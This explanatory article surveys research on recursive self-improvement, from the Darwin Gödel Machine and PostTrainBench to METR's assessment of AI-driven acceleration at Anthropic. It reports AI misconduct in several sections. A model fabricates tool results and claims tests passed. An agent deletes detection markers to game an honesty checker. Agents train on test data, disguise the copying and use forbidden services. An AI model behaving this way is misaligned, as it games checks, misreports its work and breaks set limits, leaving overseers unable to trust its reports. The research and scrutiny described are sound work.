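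Auditing remains useful even with an excellent checker. While designing a coding problem, a Llama model trained with Absolute Zero wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Python runs only the code, so a remark like this doesn't directly affect the reward. One odd passage is weak evidence of what a model would do, but Zhao and colleagues saw several and concluded that such systems still need oversight.

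*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes five levels of independence from human supervision. At the first level, people judge each attempt. At the second, reusable checkers replace those judgements. At the third, rewards no longer depend on human evaluation, and at the fourth, the system generates its own problems and environments. At the fifth, which the paper treats as an ideal, the model, rewards, problems and environments all develop together. Even then, people may have supplied the objectives, initial data, tools and safety constraints. The levels measure how much work people keep doing while the loop runs, not how much human knowledge went into it. Absolute Zero, for example, needs little continuing work but relies on a programming language that people spent decades developing.

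Extending this kind of checking to a new field usually means turning the field into something a computer can run. *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) does this for questions about cause and effect, such as how large a tumour would have been if the patient had taken a drug. A language model writes a program that simulates a small system, and running the program with one part changed gives the answer. Models improved by training on simulators they had written themselves, though Astorga and colleagues claim only a single step of self-improvement.

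The translation into code is a weak point. When a 7B Qwen model converted a medical scale for stroke severity into a program piece by piece, it succeeded in 52 of 100 trials, and in only 20 when it wrote the whole program at once. Astorga and colleagues could count the failures because they had a hand-checked reference version. Without one, a self-improvement loop could train a model on answers computed exactly by a program that is medically wrong.

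People also choose which field to work on. R-Zero suggests this choice can be fairly loose, since its results were about as good when the prompt no longer asked for maths. But its method still needs questions with clear answers, and Huang and colleagues say creative writing and dialogue remain difficult for it. Chen and colleagues say their ranking takes the goal as given. Even with a perfect checker, a loop can keep improving its answers to a question that is no longer worth asking, and its score won't show this.

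## Can agents rewrite the programs and procedures that run them?

In nearly every loop so far, people wrote the procedure for improving, including how many attempts to make and which ones to learn from, and the loop could not change it. A more ambitious system would rewrite its own program, including the parts that produce improvements. In the 2000s, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the strictest form of this idea, the Gödel machine. It is a design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the change is useful.

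A Gödel machine works on its task while searching for proofs about its own code. The proofs start from axioms that describe the code, its environment and a utility function, which assigns a value to each possible outcome. The machine switches to new code when it finds a proof that

E[utility if it switches now] > E[utility if it keeps its code and goes on searching]

where E means the expected value. Utility covers everything that happens afterwards, so the comparison includes effects on later self-improvement. The machine would reject a change that sped up the current task but ruined its ability to find better changes, if the loss outweighed the gain.

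According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), implementation became feasible only when powerful language-model agents arrived. Even these agents don't meet Schmidhuber's standard of proof. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a test-running tool to a coding agent. Whether the tool helps depends on the model's training and the task, and a tool that suits one set-up may confuse the agent in another. Nobody knows how to derive whether a tool will help from axioms about billions of weights.

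Current systems therefore make a change and test the result. Testing is practical, but it is noisy and covers only the tasks tested. It also leaves out an important part of Schmidhuber's condition, which is how well the new agent will improve itself later, because a test score measures only how well the agent works now.

### An agent that edits its own code

Coding agents are natural candidates for this approach because their scaffolds are made of code. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, started with an agent that could open and overwrite files, run commands and call on specialised sub-agents. The models' weights stayed frozen. Each round has three steps:

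1. The newest agent attempts a fixed set of benchmark problems.
2. The surrounding program selects the best agent so far.
3. That agent looks through the earlier versions and their results, chooses an improvement and writes it into the code of the next version.

"Best" depends on accuracy, cost and speed:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 s)

The formula caps the cost at $10 and the time at 300 seconds. An agent that runs out of time on a problem gets half the usual value. An agent that solves 50% of problems at $2 and 120 seconds each scores 0.60, while one that solves 60% at $5 and 200 seconds each scores 0.51, so the loop would build on the less accurate agent.

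The main run lasted 15 rounds, cost about $7,000 and mostly used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The problems included 50 from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues in software projects.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solved (%) | 17 | 14 | 17 | 22 | 38 | 30 | 37 | 33 | 27 | 47 | 46 | 44 | 44 | 27 | 53 | 51 |

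The overall rise is too large to be luck, but the headline figure of 53% is the best of 16 noisy results. With 50 problems, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points. The loop also used these problems to choose which agents to build on, so they aren't a held-out test.

Some of the changes look generally useful. The first agent could edit a file only by overwriting all of it, but later versions had tools that changed selected lines. In round 9, the agent added a tool for finding where a program defines a name. That tool may have helped partly because most of the benchmark problems were in Python.

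A separate run on maths and science questions produced little improvement. The agent often just passed the question to a sub-agent running o3-mini, a reasoning model that already did well on these tests. Robeyns and colleagues suspect some of the added reasoning steps interrupted o3-mini's own chain of thought. Rewriting the scaffold seems to help most when the model lacks a suitable tool.

People supplied the problems, the tests and the formula for choosing agents, and set the number of rounds. Part of the audit was automatic: another model checked every 30 seconds whether the agent was stuck or off task, and could stop it.

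### Telling a better agent from a better improver

Robeyns and colleagues hoped that better coding would also make later self-edits better, but their results can't show whether it did, because an agent's score can rise even if its improver never gets better. For example, if an unchanging improver tries 80 edits, each with a 10% chance of adding 5 percentage points, and discards the ones that don't help, eight edits will succeed on average, raising the score from 20% to 60%.

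The swap test described above can separate the two by having the earlier and later improvers work on the same starting system. Both improvers need the same computing budget, including the computation used for testing, because an improver that can try more edits, or test each one more thoroughly, will find better edits without being more skilful.

The comparison also needs unseen tasks. Held-out problems can show that the improved agent works outside its practice set, but testing the improver also requires unfamiliar agents or kinds of task, because it may have learned only which edits suit one codebase.

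Finally, one successful swap test doesn't show that self-improvement will continue. A better file editor makes all later edits easier, but the agent can make that improvement only once. Testing whether each improver can produce a better one requires several rounds.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues built a system that partly addresses this question. It started from a simple coding agent with a command line and a file editor, and generated 80 new agents in four repeated steps:

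1. **Archive.** A fixed rule selects a parent from an archive of working agents.
2. **Self-edit.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes a general improvement. The parent then writes it into its own code, producing a new agent.
3. **Test.** The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more in the SWE-bench run, and the strongest agents attempt another 140.
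4. **Keep.** The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The rule in the first step favours agents with high scores and few offspring. An agent that solves a share α of its tasks and has n working children gets the weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

and its chance of selection is proportional to w. An agent that scores 50% has a weight of 0.5 with no children and 0.1 with four. A childless agent that scores 20% has a weight of about 0.05, so the system can still return to it occasionally. This proved useful on SWE-bench, where the best agent's ancestors included two that had scored worse than their own parents.

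Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with simpler versions on SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages.

| Best agent's score (%) | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Always builds on the best agent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
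| Always builds on the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a noticeably smaller gain than on the 50 tasks. Such a drop is common when a search selects the highest of many noisy scores.

The gains carried over to some models and benchmarks not used during development. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its model, the agent developed on SWE-bench scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. It also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score. The agent developed on Polyglot transferred less well. It scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, up from 20.0%, and gained only about a point on Polyglot with a Claude model.

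The most relevant test of whether the improver got better is the version that keeps the archive and the selection rule but has the starting agent make every edit. It still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, so most of the full system's 30-point gain didn't require a better improver. The other 11 points may have come from agents becoming better at editing agents. Consistent with this, 51% of the full system's new agents could still edit code, compared with 33% when the starting agent made every edit.

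This evidence has several weaknesses. A run of the full system on SWE-bench took two weeks and cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for each of the two simpler versions with a cost estimate. Most of the extra money probably went on testing, because more of the full system's new agents got past the first 10 tasks, but more testing also helps the system choose good parents. The researchers ran the full system three times on Polyglot, with consistent results, but reported only one result for each simpler version. The two improvers also worked on different agents after the first edit, which wouldn't happen in a swap test.

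Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent's coding score reflects its skill at improving itself. That assumption is weaker on Polyglot because the agents used o3-mini during tests and Claude when editing themselves.

People also supplied the system's tasks and tests, wrote its archive rules, set the number of new agents and monitored the changes. When o1 proposed an improvement to the SWE-bench agents, it had access to the benchmark's private tests for the failed task. The researchers looked for solutions copied into the agents' code and found none.

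### Gaming a test of honesty

In another run, Zhang and colleagues tried to make the agents more honest about using tools. When its context was very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and its result. In one case, it wrote that tests had passed when it had not run them.

To detect imitated tool calls, the researchers had the scaffold add special markers to its records of real ones. If the markers also appeared in text that Claude wrote itself, Claude was imitating a tool call. Agents scored higher if they avoided such imitation, and could reach the maximum score of 2 if they also used tools whenever they called the model.

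One agent scored 1.67 without gaming the test. Its ancestors had tried methods such as deleting imaginary tool calls from Claude's output. Another agent scored a perfect 2 after only two rounds of edits by removing the code that added the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. Claude could still invent results, but the checker could no longer detect them.

The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that gaming was more common when the code was visible. Judged by score alone, the cheating agent would have won. Only an audit of its changes revealed that the problem remained.

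### A model that redesigns its own teamwork

Many research tasks have no automatic test. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a loop for such tasks in which one model, Qwen3.6-27B, does the work, judges it and revises the procedure.

The procedure is a written workflow for a team of copies of the model. It gives each copy a role and instructions, says what the copy should report back, and sets the order in which they work. The training tasks were research projects in finance, robotics and pharmacy, such as testing a trading strategy on past data. Each cycle changes first the workflow and then the weights:

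1. For each task, the model tries a workflow, compares the result with its best so far and writes a revised workflow. It repeats this many times.
2. The model runs the best workflow 18 times and ranks the results by comparing them in pairs.
3. Fine-tuning on the top 15 attempts teaches the model to work this way. The training data omit the workflow, so the model learns to organise a team without being told to.

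After two cycles, the model's score per output token (a token is a fragment of text) was 1.2 to 1.6 times as high as before on four research benchmarks. The scores themselves rose less on most of them and fell slightly on two coding benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Before | After one cycle | After two cycles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ScienceAgentBench (% solved) | 28.8 | 30.4 | 31.7 |
| MLR-Bench (score out of 10) | 1.58 | 1.80 | 2.40 |
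| AstaBench (% of checklist items met) | 5.3 | 5.5 | 6.7 |
| DSBench (100 = best human result) | 47.3 | 46.5 | 48.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (coding, % solved) | 37.5 | 35.3 | 35.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding, % solved) | 62.6 | 61.8 | 61.1 |

On DSBench, the score hardly changed, so the higher efficiency must have come mostly from shorter output. The largest gain, on MLR-Bench, came from finishing more papers (50 out of 60, up from 31). The average score of finished papers fell from 3.07 to 2.88, though this may be because the model was finishing harder ones. The model never delegated work on this benchmark, so teamwork can't explain the gain.

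Lee and colleagues also tested whether the model had become a better improver. They had the original model carry out two sets of workflows, its own and those written by the model after the first cycle. Two outside models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, judged the results of the trained model's workflows better in 64% of comparisons. Because the original model carried out both sets, the advantage came from the workflows.

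This is close to a swap test, and compared with the Darwin Gödel Machine study's comparisons, it is better evidence that the improver itself got better. But the trained model had already trained on eight of the 12 tasks. It had also developed its workflows with a better worker and a better judge, so the test doesn't isolate its skill at revising them. The researchers ran this test only for the first cycle.

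A further control suggests that much of the first cycle's gain was sharpening. When neither model was given instructions about teamwork, the trained model beat the original in 62% of comparisons. When both were given a general instruction to organise a team, it won 53.5%. The original model could already coordinate a team when asked, but unprompted it delegated work in only 1 of 110 attempts, compared with 87 after two cycles.

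The gains may also have grown from one cycle to the next. On three held-out tasks, the first-cycle model won 54% of comparisons with the original, and the second-cycle model won 61% against the first-cycle model. Three tasks are too few to establish a trend, especially since the first-cycle model did slightly worse than the original on two of them.

The loop had no answer key, and the model being trained was the only judge. People still designed the procedure and set the number of cycles, and a different model, GPT-5.5, wrote the tasks.

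### Agents that train other models

An agent that could train its own successor would have a much more powerful way to improve than editing a scaffold. Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested part of this ability in *PostTrainBench*. They gave agents small base models, which had only general pretraining, and asked them to raise each model's score on a chosen benchmark. An agent had ten hours, one high-end GPU and internet access, but no starter code or training data. The full test covers four base models and seven benchmarks, from maths to health advice.

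*TrainExplorer* (2026) reports scores for newer agents and describes a scaffold designed for this work. The scaffold draws on a library of over 300 research papers and changes one part of the training process at a time, so that the agent can tell which changes helped.

| | Weighted average score (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Base models | 7.5 |
| Base models with worked examples in the prompt | 18.1 |
| Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 |
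| Trained by Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9 |
| Trained by GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 |
| Trained by GLM-5.2 with the TrainExplorer scaffold | 39.0 |
| Official versions from the models' developers | 51.1 |

The early gains are less impressive than they look, because base models often fail by giving answers in the wrong format, and a few examples in the prompt fix much of this without training. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching models to follow instructions, and the newer agents have passed that point. The scaffold also matters, since GLM-5.2 scored only 31.7% with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding scaffold.

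Agents sometimes train a model to score higher on a single benchmark than the developer's official version. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one of Google's Gemma models to 89% on a test of calling software functions, compared with 67% for Google's version. But Google had to train its version for general use, while the agent could train for this one test.

### Breaking the rules of the benchmark

PostTrainBench's rules prohibit agents from training on test questions or submitting a different model. Another language model audits each run, and runs that break these rules get the base model's score. In an extended set of tests, the audit flagged 23 cases of training on test material or close copies of it, involving five agents. Claude Opus 4.6, the highest scorer in the original study, had 12 of these cases in 84 runs. In one case, it kept the logic of test problems but changed the function names,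 which made the copying harder to spot.

Other agents broke the rules in different ways:

- MiniMax M2.5 loaded an entire science test and repeated it ten times in the training data.
- Kimi K2.5 failed to train a working model and submitted the official version instead.
- GPT-5.1 Codex Max used a paid OpenAI service to generate training data. It had noted hours earlier that this was against the rules, but the instruction may have dropped out of its context by then.

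Some violations may have been mistakes. GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on questions from the function-calling test, whose public files label them "train".

Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, but their results don't show a clear pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked second, with 21.6%, and was never flagged. The audit may also have missed some violations, which would make the reported scores too high.

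### From training a model to training a successor

PostTrainBench measures skill at improving more directly than the other experiments do. All agents start with the same base models and get the same maximum time on the same hardware. The comparison resembles a swap test, except that the budgets are not fully equal. Fees for running the agents ranged from under $35 to about $910 per run.

By this measure, newer models are clearly better at improving other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.9%, and Opus 4.6, released within about six months of it, scored 23.2%. However, this progress came from Anthropic developing new models, not from agents improving themselves in a loop. The small models that the agents train also don't train other models. To test for recursion, researchers would need to have an agent train its successor, then check whether the successor is better at training models.

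*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to produce many practice tasks in post-training, so that an agent's own model can learn to do it. But post-training is only one part of AI research, and early evidence from a broader test in Owen (2026), *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, suggests that AI cannot yet automate the whole process. How much AI already speeds up research inside AI companies is a separate question.

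### The part that stays fixed

Even when an agent rewrites much of its own code, people usually write the program that manages the process. *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 45 recent systems and found that the improvement procedure is almost always fixed, and that 69% of the systems rely on targets a machine can check, such as test suites and answer keys.

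Some newer systems change more of the procedure. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes two, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can edit how they make modifications. Ren and colleagues describe the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores an agent partly by how well its descendants perform. This partly restores Schmidhuber's original condition, because an agent gets credit for improvements it makes possible later.

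Evidence that such systems get better at improving themselves is still limited. In a September survey also called *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compare studies by whether they use independent tests, control for resources, check whether gains transfer and run several rounds. They conclude that systems can keep useful changes and, "in limited settings", get better at producing later ones. They found no study that establishes unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

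Cost is one reason for the lack of evidence. Zhang and colleagues kept their archive rules fixed because letting the system change them could have required exponentially more computation. Testing a new rule would require a whole search. At $22,000 per search, trying ten rules once each would cost $220,000, and one run each might not be enough to tell a better rule from a lucky one.

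## What do AI companies' own records show?

In 1965, I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could build a better machine, which could build a better one still, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

No company has built such a machine, but AI companies already use their models to help develop the next ones. They also have far more computing power than the academic groups whose agents rewrite their own code, so their records give some idea of what happens when AI assists research on a large scale. People at these companies still work alongside the models, though.

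### What Anthropic measured

*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gives the company's internal figures. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

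Besides writing code, researchers have to think of experiments, run them and decide what to try next. Anthropic has tested Claude on versions of all three.

Anthropic tests each Claude model it releases by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

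Anthropic warns against reading the 52 as a speed-up of real training runs, because it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code left. The comparison between models is more useful because they all had the same task, and it shows that newer models are much better at one kind of research work. But Anthropic's staff developed those models with Claude's help, so the comparison doesn't show that Claude made itself better.

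In another experiment, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a performance gap that they recovered:

(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the weak supervisor's own score, and the ceiling is the strong model's score when it trains on correct answers. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, recovering 23% of the gap between them would mean scoring 64.6%, and recovering 97% would mean scoring 79.4%. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and recovered 97%.

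The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing power, while the two people they were compared with would have put in 80 hours if they worked 40-hour weeks. Anthropic adds that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and that the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. This may be because agents that test many ideas against one score tend to find ideas that suit that particular set-up.

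The third test concerned judgement. Anthropic looked through real sessions in which its researchers had worked with Claude, and found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that set the work back. It showed models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's. The judge preferred the suggestion from Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model in November 2025, in 51% of cases. By April 2026, the figure was 64% for Mythos Preview.

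These figures don't mean that Claude has better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the person had chosen badly. In 127 other moments, when the person's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If researchers made strong choices three times as often as weak ones, a model with win rates of 64% and 20% would beat them on about 31% of decisions. The improvement between models is better evidence, but with 129 moments each percentage has a standard error of about 4 points, and the judge was a Claude model.

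In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company wanted an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and that it might fail. These goals are evidence of what OpenAI is trying to do, but they can't confirm Anthropic's measurements.

### Why eight times the code isn't eight times the research

Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to work out what it implies. His simplest model splits research into coding and everything else:

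Y = q_n^β × q_o^(1−β)

Here Y is research output, q_n is the amount of code, q_o is the amount of other work, and β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If code output rises by a factor of M and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of M^β. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, that factor is √8, or about 2.8.

Other work may limit the gains from faster coding. If each experiment needs a fixed amount of thinking, faster coding helps only until researchers spend all their time thinking. Kwa replies that this can't fully explain the increase in code, because researchers limited in this way would never write eight times as much. Someone who used to spend half the day on other work could at most double that work by spending no time on coding, and would then need only twice as much code. So either the extra code is useful, or much of it isn't comparable with the old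 code.

There are good reasons to suspect the latter. In an early-2025 METR trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has become 1.83 times as long for the same work, near the middle of that range, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4 and the gain in research output to about 2.1. Researchers may also be writing code that they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page for viewing the results of one experiment. Kwa still puts the gain from coding agents at around 2.5, though he notes that others at METR disagree. A reader of Kwa's note on the forum LessWrong said that faster coding let their team test more product ideas, but that they found good ones about as often as before.

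Surveys of researchers don't settle the question either. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 research staff, and the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. In a trial by METR (2025), experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. Those tools are now old, and many of the programmers had little practice with them, but the trial clearly shows that self-reports can be wrong.

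METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked how much more value they created with AI, because a question about speed can get a different answer. If a worker uses AI to build a dashboard in ten minutes instead of a day, they save a lot of time, but the dashboard may be worth very little.

Surveys can also be poor evidence that AI is *not* speeding up research. In February 2026, Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument, objected to the survey's sample size and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but because of other evidence.

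Even if researchers get more done, overall progress speeds up by less, because experiments also need computing power. One formula that Kwa considers makes overall progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute unchanged, multiplying labour by 2.8 speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.8, and doubling the pace requires multiplying labour by 3.5. This helps explain why Anthropic could say in April 2026 that AI was well short of doubling the company's rate of progress, a month after its staff had estimated a fourfold gain in their own output.

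### METR's estimate

METR, an outside group, has since examined Anthropic's data during eleven weeks of work inside the company. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed around 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the team didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

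METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index called AECI, Anthropic's version of a scale that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny gives these figures:

| | Pace compared with the earlier period |
| --- | --- |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |
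| AECI scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The last row is the hardest to reconcile with the headline figure. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

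An estimate like this can also depend heavily on when the faster period is assumed to have started. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives an example from Anthropic's earlier figures, which ended with Mythos Preview. If the change came with Opus 4.5, the pace had risen by a factor of 1.86, but if it came with Opus 4.6, two months before Mythos Preview, the factor was 4.28. METR had data on later models, which should make its estimate steadier. But the benchmarks are becoming less useful, since the best models now get close to full marks on many of them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure in public models too.

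Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning. METR could share its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Some of the redacted material concerns progress in algorithms and possible bottlenecks. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

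METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety research and making models more capable. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

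### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It thinks other factors influenced the first part of the speed-up, in late 2025, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, measured multiplicatively, it speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses the same figure.

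Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks that AI's share is below 50%. Research compute includes the compute used to train models and to run experiments that test new ideas. A company whose researchers have more ideas to test has a strong reason to buy more research compute. Tadepalli applies the same formula as Kwa, but to software progress. If labour and research compute both triple, so does software progress, but tripling labour alone would multiply it by only 1.8.

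Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a cause, since the company might not have bought the extra compute if AI hadn't made its researchers faster. This matters for self-improvement because even when a model speeds up research, people still have to decide to buy more chips and find the money for them.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate to infer how much faster researchers must be working. Cotra is at METR but did not take part in the assessment. If better software and growing training compute each contribute half of normal progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If software progress also depends equally on labour and on compute for experiments, it grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as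 much labour.

Cotra estimates a range of about 4 to 9, then raises it to roughly 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff have informally reported a gain of about 12, which is close to Cotra's estimate, but self-reports have been badly wrong before. Kwa's figure is much lower, at 2.5, but it covers only coding and an earlier set of models. Cotra's and Kwa's figures could both be right if AI now helps with a lot more than code. If it doesn't, factors other than AI must account for more of the acceleration than METR thinks.

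### Will the gains feed on themselves?

An intelligence explosion requires each improvement to make the next one come sooner. Suppose the first model takes six months to build, and each new model speeds up its developers' work by a factor of 1.5. If later models are no harder to build, the second takes four months, the third takes less than three, and an unlimited number of generations would fit into 18 months. But if each model is also 1.5 times as hard to build as the one before, every generation takes six months and there is no explosion.

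METR's estimate compares two periods, so it doesn't show which case is closer to the truth. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.) Lifland and colleagues have already changed their forecasts in response. They now all expect that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term roughly means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

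At Anthropic, Claude writes code faster than people can review it, so human review has already become a bottleneck. The parts of a process that haven't become faster limit the speed of the whole, a principle known in computing as Amdahl's law. If review originally took a tenth of the total time, the process could become at most ten times as fast, even if everything else were instantaneous.

A company could remove that limit by having models do the reviewing, and Anthropic has partly done so. Claude reviews every proposed code change before Anthropic merges it. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. People had missed those bugs, so the reviewer is a valuable addition to human review, but it would be less reassuring as a replacement because it would have missed the rest.

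### What people still do

None of these records describes a loop without supervision. In the training-code task, people supplied the code, the correctness checks and the measure of success. In the safety project, they supplied the problem and the rubric, and a model trained on correct answers set the ceiling. In everyday work, Anthropic's staff still decide which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. They also review code, with more and more help from Claude. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

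Anthropic argues that this remaining human role may not hold progress back for long. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, are rare, and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is already good at that kind of work. Even if Claude never learns to choose good problems, each researcher can direct much more of this work than before.

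This is a reasonable argument that AI will keep speeding up research that people direct, but a weaker argument that the research would go well without them. If people do only 5% of the work, but that 5% includes noticing when a result is wrong, removing them could do damage far out of proportion to their share of the work. Errors went unnoticed in the self-grading experiments, where the scores models gave themselves kept rising after their real accuracy had started to fall. Agents also sometimes cheat to raise their scores, and in a company's research the resulting errors could affect the next model.

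Productivity figures can't measure this risk because they come from a system in which people still catch errors. A better test would give agents the same kind of project with and without human direction, then compare the results on problems neither group had seen. Anthropic's safety project comes closest, but people had already chosen a worthwhile question and a way to score the answers, which is the part of the work that matters most here.

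### How the companies have responded

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the reason.

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR had read. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's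 Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended version dated 10 November, it wrote that it had met the threshold. Anthropic attributed the decision to its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not to what it had observed from current ones. The filing therefore doesn't independently confirm METR's estimate.

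On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller experiments would continue. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. This wait acts directly on the feedback loop by postponing when a new model starts helping to build its successor. The training delay may have little effect. The AI Futures Project, which published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

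Companies have also begun to let outside assessors work inside them. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four will publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

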